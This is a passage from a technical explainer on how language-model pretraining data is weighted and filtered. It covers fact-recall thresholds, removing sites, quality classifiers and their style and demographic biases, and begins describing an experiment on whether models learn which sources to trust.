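| 10% share, but half the facts removed | 2.0 | 1.8 | Yes |
| 10% share, in a larger model where v is half as big | 1.0 | 0.9 | Yes |

With a million facts and the smaller model, the threshold is a share of one sixth, or about 17%. Training for longer changes neither benefit, so it does not help a model that has already learned as much as it can hold. Doubling a source's weight also does not affect recall if its share stays below the threshold.

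A model can learn more facts when its training data contains fewer of them. When Gu and colleagues removed a random half of the 1.28 million biographies, the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model rose from near zero to 37%, because each remaining biography appeared twice as often. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies instead, accuracy was near zero.

The theory also predicts how the threshold changes with model size. If the loss on web text falls with model size M as M^(−α), then the frequency at which a fact becomes worth storing falls as 1/M^(α+1). Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, so a model ten times as large should learn facts that are about 19 times rarer. The exponent they measured directly was slightly lower, which gives a factor of about 14.

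Real sources are less uniform than invented biographies. Wikipedia's facts vary in how common they are and how hard they are to learn, and many also appear elsewhere on the web. Gu and colleagues expect this variety to make the thresholds less sharp, but they found a similar pattern in three families of released models, Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Larger models could reliably answer questions about less popular subjects than smaller ones could, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views.

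Researchers continued training a model on a mixture containing real Wikipedia biographies. Adding compact entries with only a name, birth date and occupation increased the number of birth dates it learned by up to 20 times, without raising the biographies' total share of the mixture. The short entries let each fact appear more often in the same number of tokens.

Raising Wikipedia's weight would therefore probably help most with moderately rare facts. A model is likely to learn famous facts from other pages anyway, and the rarest may remain below the threshold. A search that uses very small models to choose weights could miss this benefit. The models used in the search for Olmo 3, for example, may be too small to store facts that a full-sized model would learn.

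Factors other than source weight also affect recall. Allen-Zhu and Li, whose method for inventing biographies Gu and colleagues adopted, found that putting a web domain before each document can reduce the harm done by low-value text.

### Removing sources altogether

Removing a publisher's pages sets its source weight to zero. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025), Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues tested this by removing from FineWeb-Edu every site that blocked AI crawlers in January 2025. Many of the sites with the most removed pages covered news, science or health. The removal cut the number of tokens by 8%. In a further test, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4%.

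They trained a model of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens from each version, then tested general knowledge and reasoning as well as facts from *New York Times* articles:

| Training text | Average on ten benchmarks | Correct answers about *New York Times* articles |
|---|---|---|
| All sites | 42.5% | 28.9% |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers | 42.8% | 27.5% |
| Also without the listed news publishers | 42.6% | 27.3% |

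The two models' benchmark averages are almost equal, and the second model's is slightly higher only because it scored 5.3 points higher on one test. Without that test, the second model would average 41.1% and the first 41.4%.

Fan and colleagues interpret the lower scores on *New York Times* questions as a loss of specific knowledge. A drop makes sense, but the evidence for it is weak because the first two models differ by only 14 answers out of 1,000, which could easily be chance. The passages that the models without the blocked sites reproduced word for word from the newspaper's articles were also shorter.

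Removing a publisher's site gives it a weight of zero, but its reporting can still influence the model through copies on other sites. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a long passage with a *New York Times* page. After the removal, 0.267% did, and many of those matches came from sites that had republished the newspaper's text.

Specialist knowledge was more sensitive. Fan and colleagues took a model that had trained on 1.6 trillion tokens without the blocked sites and trained it for another 100 billion tokens. Restoring blocked medical sites for this last stage raised its score on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and its score on health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring news sites or mathematics and science sites did not consistently improve scores on the matching tests.

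The medical benefit was much less clear in a shorter experiment, where the model trained on 90 billion tokens and then another 10 billion. The score on biomedical research fell from 57.4% to 57.0%, while the score on health and science claims rose from 41.5% to 42.1%. The benefit may have been less clear because specialist medical facts are rare and a model learns few of them in a short run, even when their source is available.

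### Disputed claims

None of these experiments shows which source a model follows when two sources disagree. In the invented biographies, each person has only one birthplace, so a model either learns it or does not. Benchmarks usually accept one answer per question and do not record which training documents supported or contradicted it.

The closest result comes from Fan and colleagues, who tested models on questions that other researchers had altered to mislead language models. The model trained without blocked sites did noticeably worse on these questions. This suggests that text from those sites helps a model reject some false statements, but the test did not involve conflicting claims from different sources.

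A direct experiment would put one answer to a question in an encyclopedia and a different answer on web pages, then vary the encyclopedia's weight in training and ask the model the question. If the model's response depended only on how often each answer appeared, the encyclopedia's answer would become more likely as its share of the mentions grew. The threshold results complicate this prediction, because a small model might not store either answer.

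A model might give the encyclopedia's answer over a competing one only because that answer appeared more often in its training data, not because the source was an encyclopedia. To separate the effect of the source from that of repetition, researchers would have to include both answers equally often and change only the apparent source.

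## How quality classifiers choose pages

The web has too many sites for developers to weight each one, so they rank pages with a quality classifier, which scores only the text of each page.

### The standard algorithm

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, a study from Apple, describe the usual method:

1. Choose a reference set, such as encyclopedia articles or clear answers to questions. The set can be far too small to train a language model on.
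2. Turn each document into a vector, a list of numbers that summarises it. Nait Saada and colleagues used sBert, a small language model that produces 384 numbers per document. A popular alternative is fastText, a faster program that averages learned vectors for a document's words and short phrases.
3. Train a classifier to tell reference documents from random web pages, using equal numbers of each.
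4. Score every web page from 0 to 1.
5. Keep the fraction k of pages with the highest scores.

In their version, the classifier is a logistic regression, which computes the score as

s = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + b))

Each v is a number in the page's vector, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Some of the random web pages are excellent, but all of them are labeled ordinary in the training data.

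### Choosing the reference set

Early filters treated similarity to Wikipedia as quality. Some developers used a small language model instead of a classifier. They trained it on Wikipedia, sometimes with books added, and kept the web pages that it predicted with low perplexity. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC* project, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) still use a filter of this kind, but only on pages that their classifiers score poorly. They had found that their older filters together removed 18% of the text that a newer classifier rated highly.

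GPT-3's developers used a classifier to choose web pages, but kept some lower-scoring pages at random. For the first LLaMA, Meta trained a classifier to recognise pages that Wikipedia articles cite as references. Its training examples reflect Wikipedia editors' choices of sources, but the classifier scores a page only on its text, so a page can pass because it reads like a cited source, even if no editor would cite it.

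Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, a project usually known as DCLM, compared reference sets directly. They trained a fastText classifier on each one, kept the top 10% of pages, and trained a model of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens of the result. The scores below average 22 tests, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect:

| Reference set | Average score |
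|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and web pages linked from Reddit, similar to GPT-3's | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a machine-written collection of instructions and answers. ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") is a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the reference set used its high-scoring posts. Pages that resembled these answers made better training data than pages that resembled Wikipedia. Part of the advantage may arise because many of the tests consist of questions. The DCLM team also lacked the computing power to measure properly how much scores vary between training runs.

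The same project tested PageRank, a measure of authority that is high for pages that many well-linked pages link to. Keeping the 20% of pages with the highest PageRank gave a score of 26.1 with a smaller model, compared with 27.5 for rule-based filters and deduplication alone and 30.2 for the best fastText classifier. On these tests, a page's style and content were a much better guide than the links to it.

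A good classifier can also reduce the benefit of adding named sources. When Li and colleagues replaced a third of the web text with Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers, code, and Stack Exchange questions, scores rose by 1.4 to 2.2 points for three less carefully filtered web collections but fell by 1.2 points for the DCLM collection.

### Copying a language model's ratings

Another design uses ratings instead of a reference set. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how FineWeb-Edu's developers had Llama 3, a large model from Meta, rate 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Rating the whole web this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to predict the ratings and ran it on 15 trillion tokens of text. *TBDFiltering* (2026) calls this approach "student-teacher quality filtering".

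Llama 3 was instructed to rate each page by adding points one at a time. A page got a point for containing some information relevant to education, and further points for covering school subjects, being coherent, having a clear and consistent style, and suiting young pupils. None of the points depended on whether the page was correct. The developers asked for school-level material because they did not want the model to favor highly technical pages, such as abstracts of research papers. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) examines how such classifiers respond when pages are rewritten in the style of Wikipedia.

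The developers kept pages that the small model rated 3 or higher, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. Models of 1.71 billion parameters trained on these pages scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Models trained on unselected FineWeb pages scored 33% on MMLU and 46% on ARC.

### Classifiers in recent models

Olmo 3 uses the DCLM design with a larger reference set. Ettinger and colleagues kept OpenHermes and ELI5 and added UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of chatbot conversations, so chatbots wrote much of the reference set. A web page that explains its subject the way a chatbot would can score well even if it doesn't resemble an encyclopedia article.

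Nemotron-CC combines three classifiers. One is DCLM's, and the other two follow the FineWeb-Edu design but are trained to reproduce ratings from different large models. Su and colleagues used each classifier to sort the pages into 20 bands of about 5% each, numbered from 0 to 19, and gave each page the highest of its three band numbers. The top band ended up with 12.6% of the text. It would have held only about 5% if all three classifiers had put the same pages in their top bands, so those bands apparently often contained different pages.

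To test how useful each band was for training, the team then took a partly trained model of 8 billion parameters and continued its training with extra text from one band at a time. They grouped the 20 bands into five quality levels based on the results of nine tests. After training on 1 trillion tokens, a model that used the best part of Nemotron-CC scored 59.0 on MMLU, compared with 53.4 for one that used DCLM's pages. The classifiers may not account for all of this gain, because that part of Nemotron-CC also includes text written by a language model.

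If a pipeline uses the highest score from several classifiers, a page can pass when any one of them rates it highly. The *CuraWeb* pipeline is stricter. Li and colleagues score each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and remove it if any one score is too low. This cut their collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

Classifiers for other languages mostly follow the same designs. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes FineWeb2-HQ, which has a separate classifier for each of 20 languages, and MuRating, which covers 17 languages using machine translation and the scores of English classifiers. Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, tested whether a classifier needs examples in the language it filters. They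 trained a classifier on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic, then used it to select French pages. A language model trained on those pages scored higher on average than one trained on pages chosen by a French classifier.

Turki and colleagues could not tell whether the classifier had learned features of meaning or only formatting that the reference documents shared across languages. Their reference sets also included questions from a multilingual version of MMLU, and they tested on versions of MMLU, so some of the benefit of filtering may come from selecting pages that resemble exam questions.

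The FineWeb-Edu developers report that Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 also used classifiers for educational content. Outsiders cannot check which classifier designs the leading commercial models use now.

### Why a less typical page can rank higher

It is natural to assume that a quality classifier picks the web pages that most resemble the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues show mathematically that this is only partly true. Let p_ref be the probability of finding a page in the reference set, and p_web the probability of finding it on the web. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of documents from each, would give the page the score

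s = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web) = r / (1 + r), where r = p_ref / p_web

The score rises with r, so ranking pages by score is the same as ranking them by r. A page can have a high r because it is common in the reference set or because it is rare on the web.

In an invented example, the reference set and the web contain four kinds of pages, and the classifier gives every page of one kind the same score:

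| Kind of page | Share of reference set | Share of web | r | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science explanations | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.91 |
| How-to answers | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.67 |
| Forum chat | 9% | 27% | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Advertisements | 1% | 40% | 0.025 | 0.02 |

Science explanations are half as common as how-to answers in the reference set but a tenth as common on the web, so they rank higher.

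A stricter filter can make the collection less like the reference set. If the developer keeps the top 33% of pages, the collection contains how-to answers and science explanations, which together make up 90% of the reference set. Keeping only the top 3% removes every how-to answer, the most common kind of page in the reference set.

This analysis applies better to some designs than to others. A perplexity filter ranks pages roughly by p_ref alone, so it would tend to put the how-to answers first. FineWeb-Edu's classifier predicts ratings instead of separating two sets of documents, so its scores need not follow r.

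### Better test scores, worse predictions

Nait Saada and colleagues tested the theory with models of 350 million parameters. They filtered a large web collection with five reference sets:

- OpenOrca, a collection of answers written by GPT models
- KnowledgePile, a set of knowledge-rich web pages
- OpenHermes combined with ELI5
- OpenWebMath, a set of mathematical web pages
- ARC-Easy, the easier part of the ARC science questions

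Researchers varied the fraction of pages they kept, and always kept enough to train without repeating any text. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on ARC-Easy. The exception was OpenWebMath, where accuracy fell when the filter was very strict, probably because the remaining pages were too specialised.

Moderate filtering improved how well a model predicted the reference set used to choose its training pages, but strict filtering made its predictions worse. ARC-Easy was the only exception. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages, but the same models did better on the science questions.

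To explain this, Nait Saada and colleagues divided KnowledgePile's documents into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, models got steadily better at predicting the highest-scoring part and much worse at predicting the lowest-scoring part. The classifier had in effect filtered the reference set too, favoring the documents least like the ordinary web. Those documents were also closer to the ARC-Easy questions. Extra training on only the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a larger model's ARC-Easy score, while the same amount of training on the full set did not.

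The same study also compared the classifier with importance sampling, which chooses web pages so that their overall mix matches the reference set's. In the invented example, it would aim for 60% how-to answers and 30% science explanations. Models trained on these samples predicted the reference set better than models trained on the classifier's pages. They also scored higher on ARC-Easy when the reference set was ARC-Easy, but lower when it was OpenOrca.

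Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly by removing bad pages, and that developers should not expect it to find a small "golden" collection. Their experiments clearly show that the selected pages do not simply match the reference set in style and content. It is less clear why the test scores rise. Removing junk would raise them, but so would choosing pages close to the test questions, and the researchers found signs of both. Most of the experiments also used only one test and small models.

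In another experiment, the researchers used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of web pages and treated this large collection as a new reference set. A model trained directly on it scored 50.1%, while a model trained on the top 1% of web pages, as ranked by a classifier that used the reference set, scored 53.8%. The researchers present this as evidence that filtered web text can be better than the reference set. However, this reference set was also filtered web text, so the result does not show that web pages can beat a large collection of carefully edited writing.

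The classifier can also favor features unrelated to quality. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, and the classifier trained on them gave short pages higher scores. Using only the longer OpenOrca documents did not remove this bias. It disappeared only when the researchers also used shorter web pages as the ordinary examples, so that length no longer separated the two groups.

### Does the score measure quality?

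If a score measures quality, training on high-scoring text might be expected to help a model even with low-scoring text. Nait Saada and colleagues turned this idea into a test. They call one dataset better conditioned than another if

L(clean → dirty) ≤ L(dirty → dirty)

Here L(clean → dirty) is the loss on the dirty dataset after training on the clean one, and L(dirty → dirty) is the loss after training on the same amount of dirty text. With perfect training, L(clean → dirty) could not be lower than L(dirty → dirty), because the second model trains on the same kind of text it is tested on. In practice it can be lower, because training is imperfect and clean text can be easier to learn from.

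The first trial of the test used text whose quality was controlled by shuffling the words in some documents. Models trained on less shuffled collections usually predicted more shuffled collections better than even the models trained on those collections did. The test therefore worked roughly as expected when the difference in quality was obvious.

Nait Saada and colleagues divided web pages into bands by a quality classifier's scores. Models trained on some of the middle bands predicted the top 5% of pages better than models trained on that top 5%. The middle bands may have contained more varied text. The researchers conclude that the score is closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject than to a general measure of quality.

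This definition of quality is demanding and rather narrow. The test measures how easily a model learns from text, so a collection of simple, fluent falsehoods could pass where a collection of accurate specialist articles fails. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that a page with a higher score is always better.

Filtering may also matter less when developers have more computing power. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it, one of which used the full DCLM pipeline, including its classifier. Small models usually did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted three other text collections best when trained on the unfiltered sample.

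The comparison with DCLM is limited because DCLM's pipeline kept only 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so long training runs had to repeat that text many times. Mohri and colleagues were looking for the best result each dataset could give with any amount of compute, while most developers have a fixed amount. They estimate that training on a full 240-trillion-token crawl could beat training on text selected by one set of rule-based filters at about 10³⁰ calculations. That is over a million times as many as Su and colleagues needed to train an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The estimate does not cover quality classifiers.

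Mohri and colleagues mention that false content could still harm a large model if it looks identical to high-quality text. They did not find large amounts of such content in Common Crawl. A quality classifier would offer little protection against it, because the content would score highly.

### From scores to repetition

Most of the filters above either keep a page or discard it. For Olmo 3, the score also sets how often training repeats a page. Within each topic, Ettinger and colleagues rank the pages from x = 0 for the lowest score to x = 1 for the highest, and set the number of repetitions with a curve:

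f(x) = 0 if x is below 0.4

f(x) = C (x − 0.4)^p e^(λ(x − 0.4)) otherwise

The bottom 40% of pages are therefore never used. The values of p and λ control how steeply the curve rises, and C controls its height. For each topic, a computer searches for values that meet two conditions:

- The area under the curve must equal the number of tokens wanted from the topic divided by the number available.
- The average height of the curve over the top 5% of pages must be no more than 7.

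Suppose a topic has 100 billion tokens and the developers want 100 billion, so the area must be 1. With p = 2 and λ = 0, C is about 13.9. Averaging the curve over bands of 5% gives these numbers of repetitions:

| Pages, ranked by score | Times used in training |
|---|---|
| Bottom 40% | 0 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.2 |
| 70% to 75% | 1.5 |
| 90% to 95% | 3.8 |
| Top 5% | 4.6 |

The training text is the same size as the original collection, but 23% of it comes from the top 5% of pages. A claim on one of those pages gets about 21 times the weight of the same claim on a page just above the middle of the ranking. This is much larger than the difference in weight between Wikipedia and the average web page in Olmo 3.

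Ettinger and colleagues compared this method with keeping the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50% of pages. They trained models of 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, repeating pages as often as each choice would require in a full-length run. Keeping the top 5% would mean using each page about 11 times. They measured how well the models predicted correct answers, in bits per byte, where lower is better. On question answering, the method scored 1.000 and the best cut-off scored 1.031. The difference was larger for mathematics (0.740 against 0.843) and code (0.719 against 0.880).

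A separate set of runs compared repeating high-scoring pages with changing the weights of topics. On question answering, changing only the topic weights gave 1.005, repeating high-scoring pages alone gave 1.022, and doing both gave 0.993. On code, repeating high-scoring pages helped more than changing the topic weights.

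## What quality classifiers reward besides content

A developer who repeats high-scoring pages also repeats whatever features raised their scores. These features include what a page teaches, but also its style, subject or author. Researchers can isolate the effect of style by scoring the same information written in two styles.

### The same pages in Wikipedia style

Mateusz Klimaszewski and Piotr Andruszkiewicz ran this test in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They had Qwen 2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model, rewrite 100,000 random pages from FineWeb as Wikipedia-style articles. They instructed the model to keep every fact, name, place and date, add nothing new, and stay within about 10% of the original length.

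They then scored both versions with three classifiers that rate educational value from 0 to 5. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two came from the Nemotron-CC project:

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that crossed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral version | 1.17 | 1.60 | just over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron version | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

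The last column covers pages that originally scored 2 or lower and passed the usual threshold of 3 after rewriting. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper gives 6% in the body and about 7% in the abstract. The abstract's figure may be a mistake, since it matches the one for the Mixtral version.

An extra 6% is a lot for a filter that kept only about 9% of FineWeb's tokens. The 9% counts tokens rather than pages, but the comparison suggests that rewriting every page before filtering could make the filtered collection much larger. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose the least of the three, yet about 1% of the rewritten pages passed even at a threshold of 4.

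The effect varied from page to page. A lesson on binary code, which already scored 4.17, fell to 4.15. A review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76, though the rewritten version still teaches the reader almost nothing about tea. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku went from −0.04 to 1.79.

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz sampled 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains and scored them with FineWeb-Edu's classifier before and after rewriting. The average score rose in every domain. In books and literature, roughly three quarters of the rewritten pages scored close to or above the median original page.

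### What the test leaves open

All three classifiers build on the same small language model and were trained to predict larger models' ratings, so the results may not apply to classifiers trained on a reference set, such as DCLM's. They also process at most 512 tokens at a time (a few hundred words). A rewrite that moved the main information to the start of a long page could therefore raise the page's score by changing which content the classifier processes.

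The experiment tested no style other than Wikipedia's. Qwen may have raised the scores by removing clutter and completing sentences, and a tidy news report or blog post might have scored just as well. The results show that presentation affects the score, but not that the classifiers respond to Wikipedia's style in particular.

The rewriting also changed some of the content. In the tea review, it replaced "yesterday" with "recently", despite instructions to keep exact dates. A change this small is unlikely to explain a rise of more than two points, but larger ones could have affected other pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and treat their figures as approximate.

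To find out where the problem starts, the researchers had three master's students rate each of 100 pages using the instructions written for FineWeb-Edu's LLM ratings. The students' scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1, a close relative of the model whose ratings trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier. The researchers conclude that much of the problem comes from the LLM's ratings.

This evidence is limited because it comes from pages chosen for having the largest score differences between the two versions. The gap could be smaller on ordinary pages. Students who graded more strictly would also produce such a gap, even if style didn't influence them. A better test would have people rate both versions of each page and compare the change in their scores with the change in the LLM's.

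Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people with an agenda could use this weakness to get their pages into training data, but they did not test pages with false claims. They also did not train a language model on the newly admitted pages, so it is unknown whether those pages would make a model better or worse.

### Is clear writing a benefit in itself?

A defender of these classifiers could argue that they work as intended, since FineWeb-Edu's rating instructions reward clear writing. A language model may also learn more from an organised page than from a rambling one, in which case the rewritten page deserves its higher score.

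Experiments that select pages for good writing give mixed support to this reply. In *QuRating*, Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens selected for different traits. The model trained on polished writing averaged 45.0% on ten tests, the same as with random selection, while the model trained on text selected for educational value averaged 46.7%. The polished-writing model was slightly better than the random-selection model at predicting unseen text, with a perplexity of 8.90 against 8.96.

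*Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) found a larger benefit with models of the same size but different tests. Selecting pages by the *QuRating* measure of writing style raised the average test score from 43.8% to 45.8%. Selecting for readability raised it to 45.9%, and selecting for educational value raised it to 46.2%.

Neither experiment isolates the effect of clear writing, because well-written pages may also contain better information. Even if clarity helps a model learn, it helps the model learn a page's errors too. A well-organised article with the wrong date could teach that date more effectively than a muddled one. The reply therefore supports using the score to judge how easily a model can learn from a page, but not whether the page is reliable.

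### Favored subjects and formats

Classifiers also change the mix of subjects and formats in the training data. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 topics and 24 formats. They then used two classifiers to select the highest-scoring 30 billion tokens. The table gives some kinds of pages as a share of the text before and after selection:

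| Kind of page | Before | FineWeb-Edu classifier | DCLM classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: science and technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Topic: history | 2.3% | 9.0% | 3.2% |
| Topic: entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Format: knowledge articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |
| Format: academic writing | 2.7% | 9.7% | 4.9% |
| Format: news articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Format: comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
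| Format: user reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Knowledge articles are neutral, objective pieces from reputable publishers or moderated sites such as Wikipedia. FineWeb-Edu's classifier multiplied their share by 4.2, a larger increase than for any other format. DCLM's classifier increased their share less and also increased the share of comment sections, probably because its reference set includes Reddit answers. Both classifiers reduced the share of news articles, so filtering does not always increase the share of formats associated with authority.

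To find out how much these shifts matter, Wettig and colleagues copied the proportions of topics and formats from each classifier's selection but chose pages at random within each topic and format. A model of about 1 billion parameters averaged 51.6% on nine tests after training on unselected text and 54.2% after training on FineWeb-Edu's selection. Copying only the proportions gave 53.8%, which recovered 84% of the gain. For DCLM's selection, it recovered only 35%.

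FineWeb-Edu's classifier therefore seems to help mostly by keeping more of certain kinds of pages, rather than by finding the best page of each kind. The percentages are imprecise, since a quarter-point change in one average would move FineWeb-Edu's figure by about ten percentage points. But they suggest one reason rewriting raises scores. A tea review rewritten in Wikipedia style looks less like a user review, which the classifier rarely keeps, and more like a knowledge article, which it often keeps.

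These preferences can reduce a model's performance in other areas. A model trained on the text FineWeb-Edu selected scored 56.0% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations, while one trained on unselected text scored 57.5%. The best topic mix found in a search for this test had nearly three times the original share of pages on homes and hobbies, whereas FineWeb-Edu's classifier halved that share.

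### Whose writing gets through

Researchers had already found that earlier filters favored some groups of writers. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the filter used for GPT-3 from its published description and used it to score 910,000 newspaper articles from 1,410 American high schools.

Newspapers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest. For example, a doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the score, after controlling for the other factors. Together, the measured factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools.

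Subject and style had larger effects. Student opinion pieces about the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9.

*AboutMe* (Lucy et al., 2024) studies whose pages English-language filters remove, using the descriptions that people and organisations write about themselves on their websites. Pages about online shops and women's fashion were among those removed most often.

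*QuRating* applied its ratings to the same dataset and selected 10% of the pages, so a group that the ratings neither favored nor disfavored would keep about 10% of its pages. Selecting for required expertise kept 24% of postdoctoral researchers' pages but only 6% of rappers' and florists' pages. Selecting for educational value kept 7% of hairstylists' pages. The differences between world regions were smaller, with 8% to 13% of pages kept. Always choosing the highest-rated pages, instead of giving them better odds of selection, made all of these differences much larger.

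Much of this difference may come from what people write about. A hairstylist's website often lists services and prices, while a researcher's describes research. Either way, some occupations are less represented in the training data.

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested how 16 newer filters for language, toxicity or quality treat African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules. Most were more likely to keep text in the English associated with white Americans than text in African American Language. The researchers' software identified African American Language in about 0.03% of a sample of FineWeb documents but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu documents, roughly a thirtyfold drop.

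But the software makes many mistakes. When native speakers checked documents it had identified in another web collection, they found features of the language in fewer than half. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of musicians. Part of the thirtyfold drop may therefore come from removing lyrics pages and junk rather than ordinary writing by African Americans.

### Rating traits separately

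A single quality score combines clarity, subject and difficulty, so some researchers rate these traits separately. For *QuRating*, Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts on four questions:

- Which has the more polished and beautiful writing style?
- Which contains more facts and trivia?
- Which has more educational value?
- Which requires more expertise to understand?

They collected judgements on 250,000 pairs and trained a smaller model to turn them into a rating s for each text, using the formula

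probability that B beats A = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

If page B's rating is one point higher than page A's, B should win about 73% of comparisons between them. The researchers then chose pages at random, with probability proportional to e^(s/τ), where s is a page's rating and τ controls how strongly the ratings affect the choice. At τ = 2, a page rated one standard deviation above another is about 1.65 times as likely to be chosen.

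Without this randomness, taking only the pages rated highest for educational value gave an average test score of 40.2%, worse than choosing pages without any ratings. The selection was probably too narrow. Wettig and colleagues noticed that some pages rated highly for educational value were merely about schools and universities.

In *DataMan*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 14 criteria, including coherence, originality, professionalism and an overall score. To choose the criteria, they asked GPT-4 to explain why certain texts were unusually easy or hard for a language model to predict. They then had GPT-4 rate 35,700 documents from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to imitate the ratings.

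For *Meta-rater*, Zhuang and colleagues combined 25 existing and new scores into one:

combined score = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w₂₅Q₂₅

The combined score gives a weight to each of several single scores, such as readability or the fraction of capital letters. The weights were chosen by a search that used many small training runs, as *RegMix* does for the shares of sources. The combined score gave an average of 47.0% on the tests, compared with 46.2% for the best single score.

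Of the 25 scores, 22 got weights between 3.7% and 5.6%, where equal weighting would have given each 4%. Educational value got the most weight, and writing style got only 0.05%. That low weight does not show that style is irrelevant, because the readability and fluency scores measure some of the same things and got about 4% each.

### Do any of these ratings check facts?

None of these three systems compares a page's claims with an outside source. Some of the traits sound as if they measure truth, but their definitions are different:

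| System | Trait | What the rater judges |
|---|---|---|
| *QuRating* | Facts and trivia | Which text has more facts, especially obscure ones |
| *DataMan* | Accuracy | Errors in grammar, spelling and references within the text, and precision of expression |
| *Meta-rater* | Professionalism | How much expertise a reader needs |

Wettig and colleagues added the word "trivia" partly because it helped GPT-3.5 pick out facts about fictional worlds. A page listing the kings of an invented country could therefore score well on this trait.

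Peng and colleagues checked the *DataMan* accuracy rating using documents such as academic journals and technical manuals as good examples, and social media posts, personal blogs and informal emails as poor ones. Across all the criteria, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of human raters more than 95% of the time. But a rater could do well on the accuracy examples by recognising the type of document, without checking any statements in it.

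The *Meta-rater* instructions for professionalism come closest to separating content from style. The rater, a large language model, must consider the depth and accuracy of the content and ignore style, grammar and spelling. But it sees only the text, and the points depend mainly on how difficult the text is. It may detect a false statement about a familiar subject, but it cannot look up facts about an unfamiliar one. The much smaller model that imitates its ratings probably detects even fewer false statements.

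Gururangan and colleagues ran their copy of GPT-3's filter on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a fact-checking site rated as reliable and 7,700 from outlets it rated as unreliable. The two sets of scores did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.085). With samples this large, that p-value means the share of articles below any given score differed by at most about two percentage points.

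The ratings apply to whole outlets, and an unreliable outlet can publish many accurate articles. A filter that recognised false articles might therefore show a smaller gap between outlets than between true and false articles. But a gap this small suggests that GPT-3's filter did little to exclude unreliable news written in a professional style.

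## Whether models learn which sources to trust

Quality filters let through a lot of unreliable text, so a model trains on both reliable and unreliable pages. The model could still learn to absorb new claims more readily from sites whose earlier statements were consistent with the rest of the training data.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this idea and call the effect implicit meta-learning. It is meta-learning because the model learns something about how to learn, and implicit because ordinary training produces it.

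### Two random tags

The researchers started with Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it, meaning that they trained it further on a small dataset made for the purpose. The dataset covered 4,000 famous people, with an alias (a random string of letters) in place of each name. It had two kinds of documents:

- Questions and answers about an alias. One might ask what xyz did and answer that xyz was a queen.
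- Definitions, which link an alias to a person. Each consists of a tag, the alias and the person's name.

The tags were random strings of six characters, so pretraining could not have given them a meaning. In the first stage of training, one tag marked reliable definitions. If a definition with that tag identified xyz as Cleopatra, all the answers about xyz were true of Cleopatra. The other tag marked unreliable definitions, where the answers never fitted the person named. Definitions and questions were separate documents, so the model had to connect them across the dataset.

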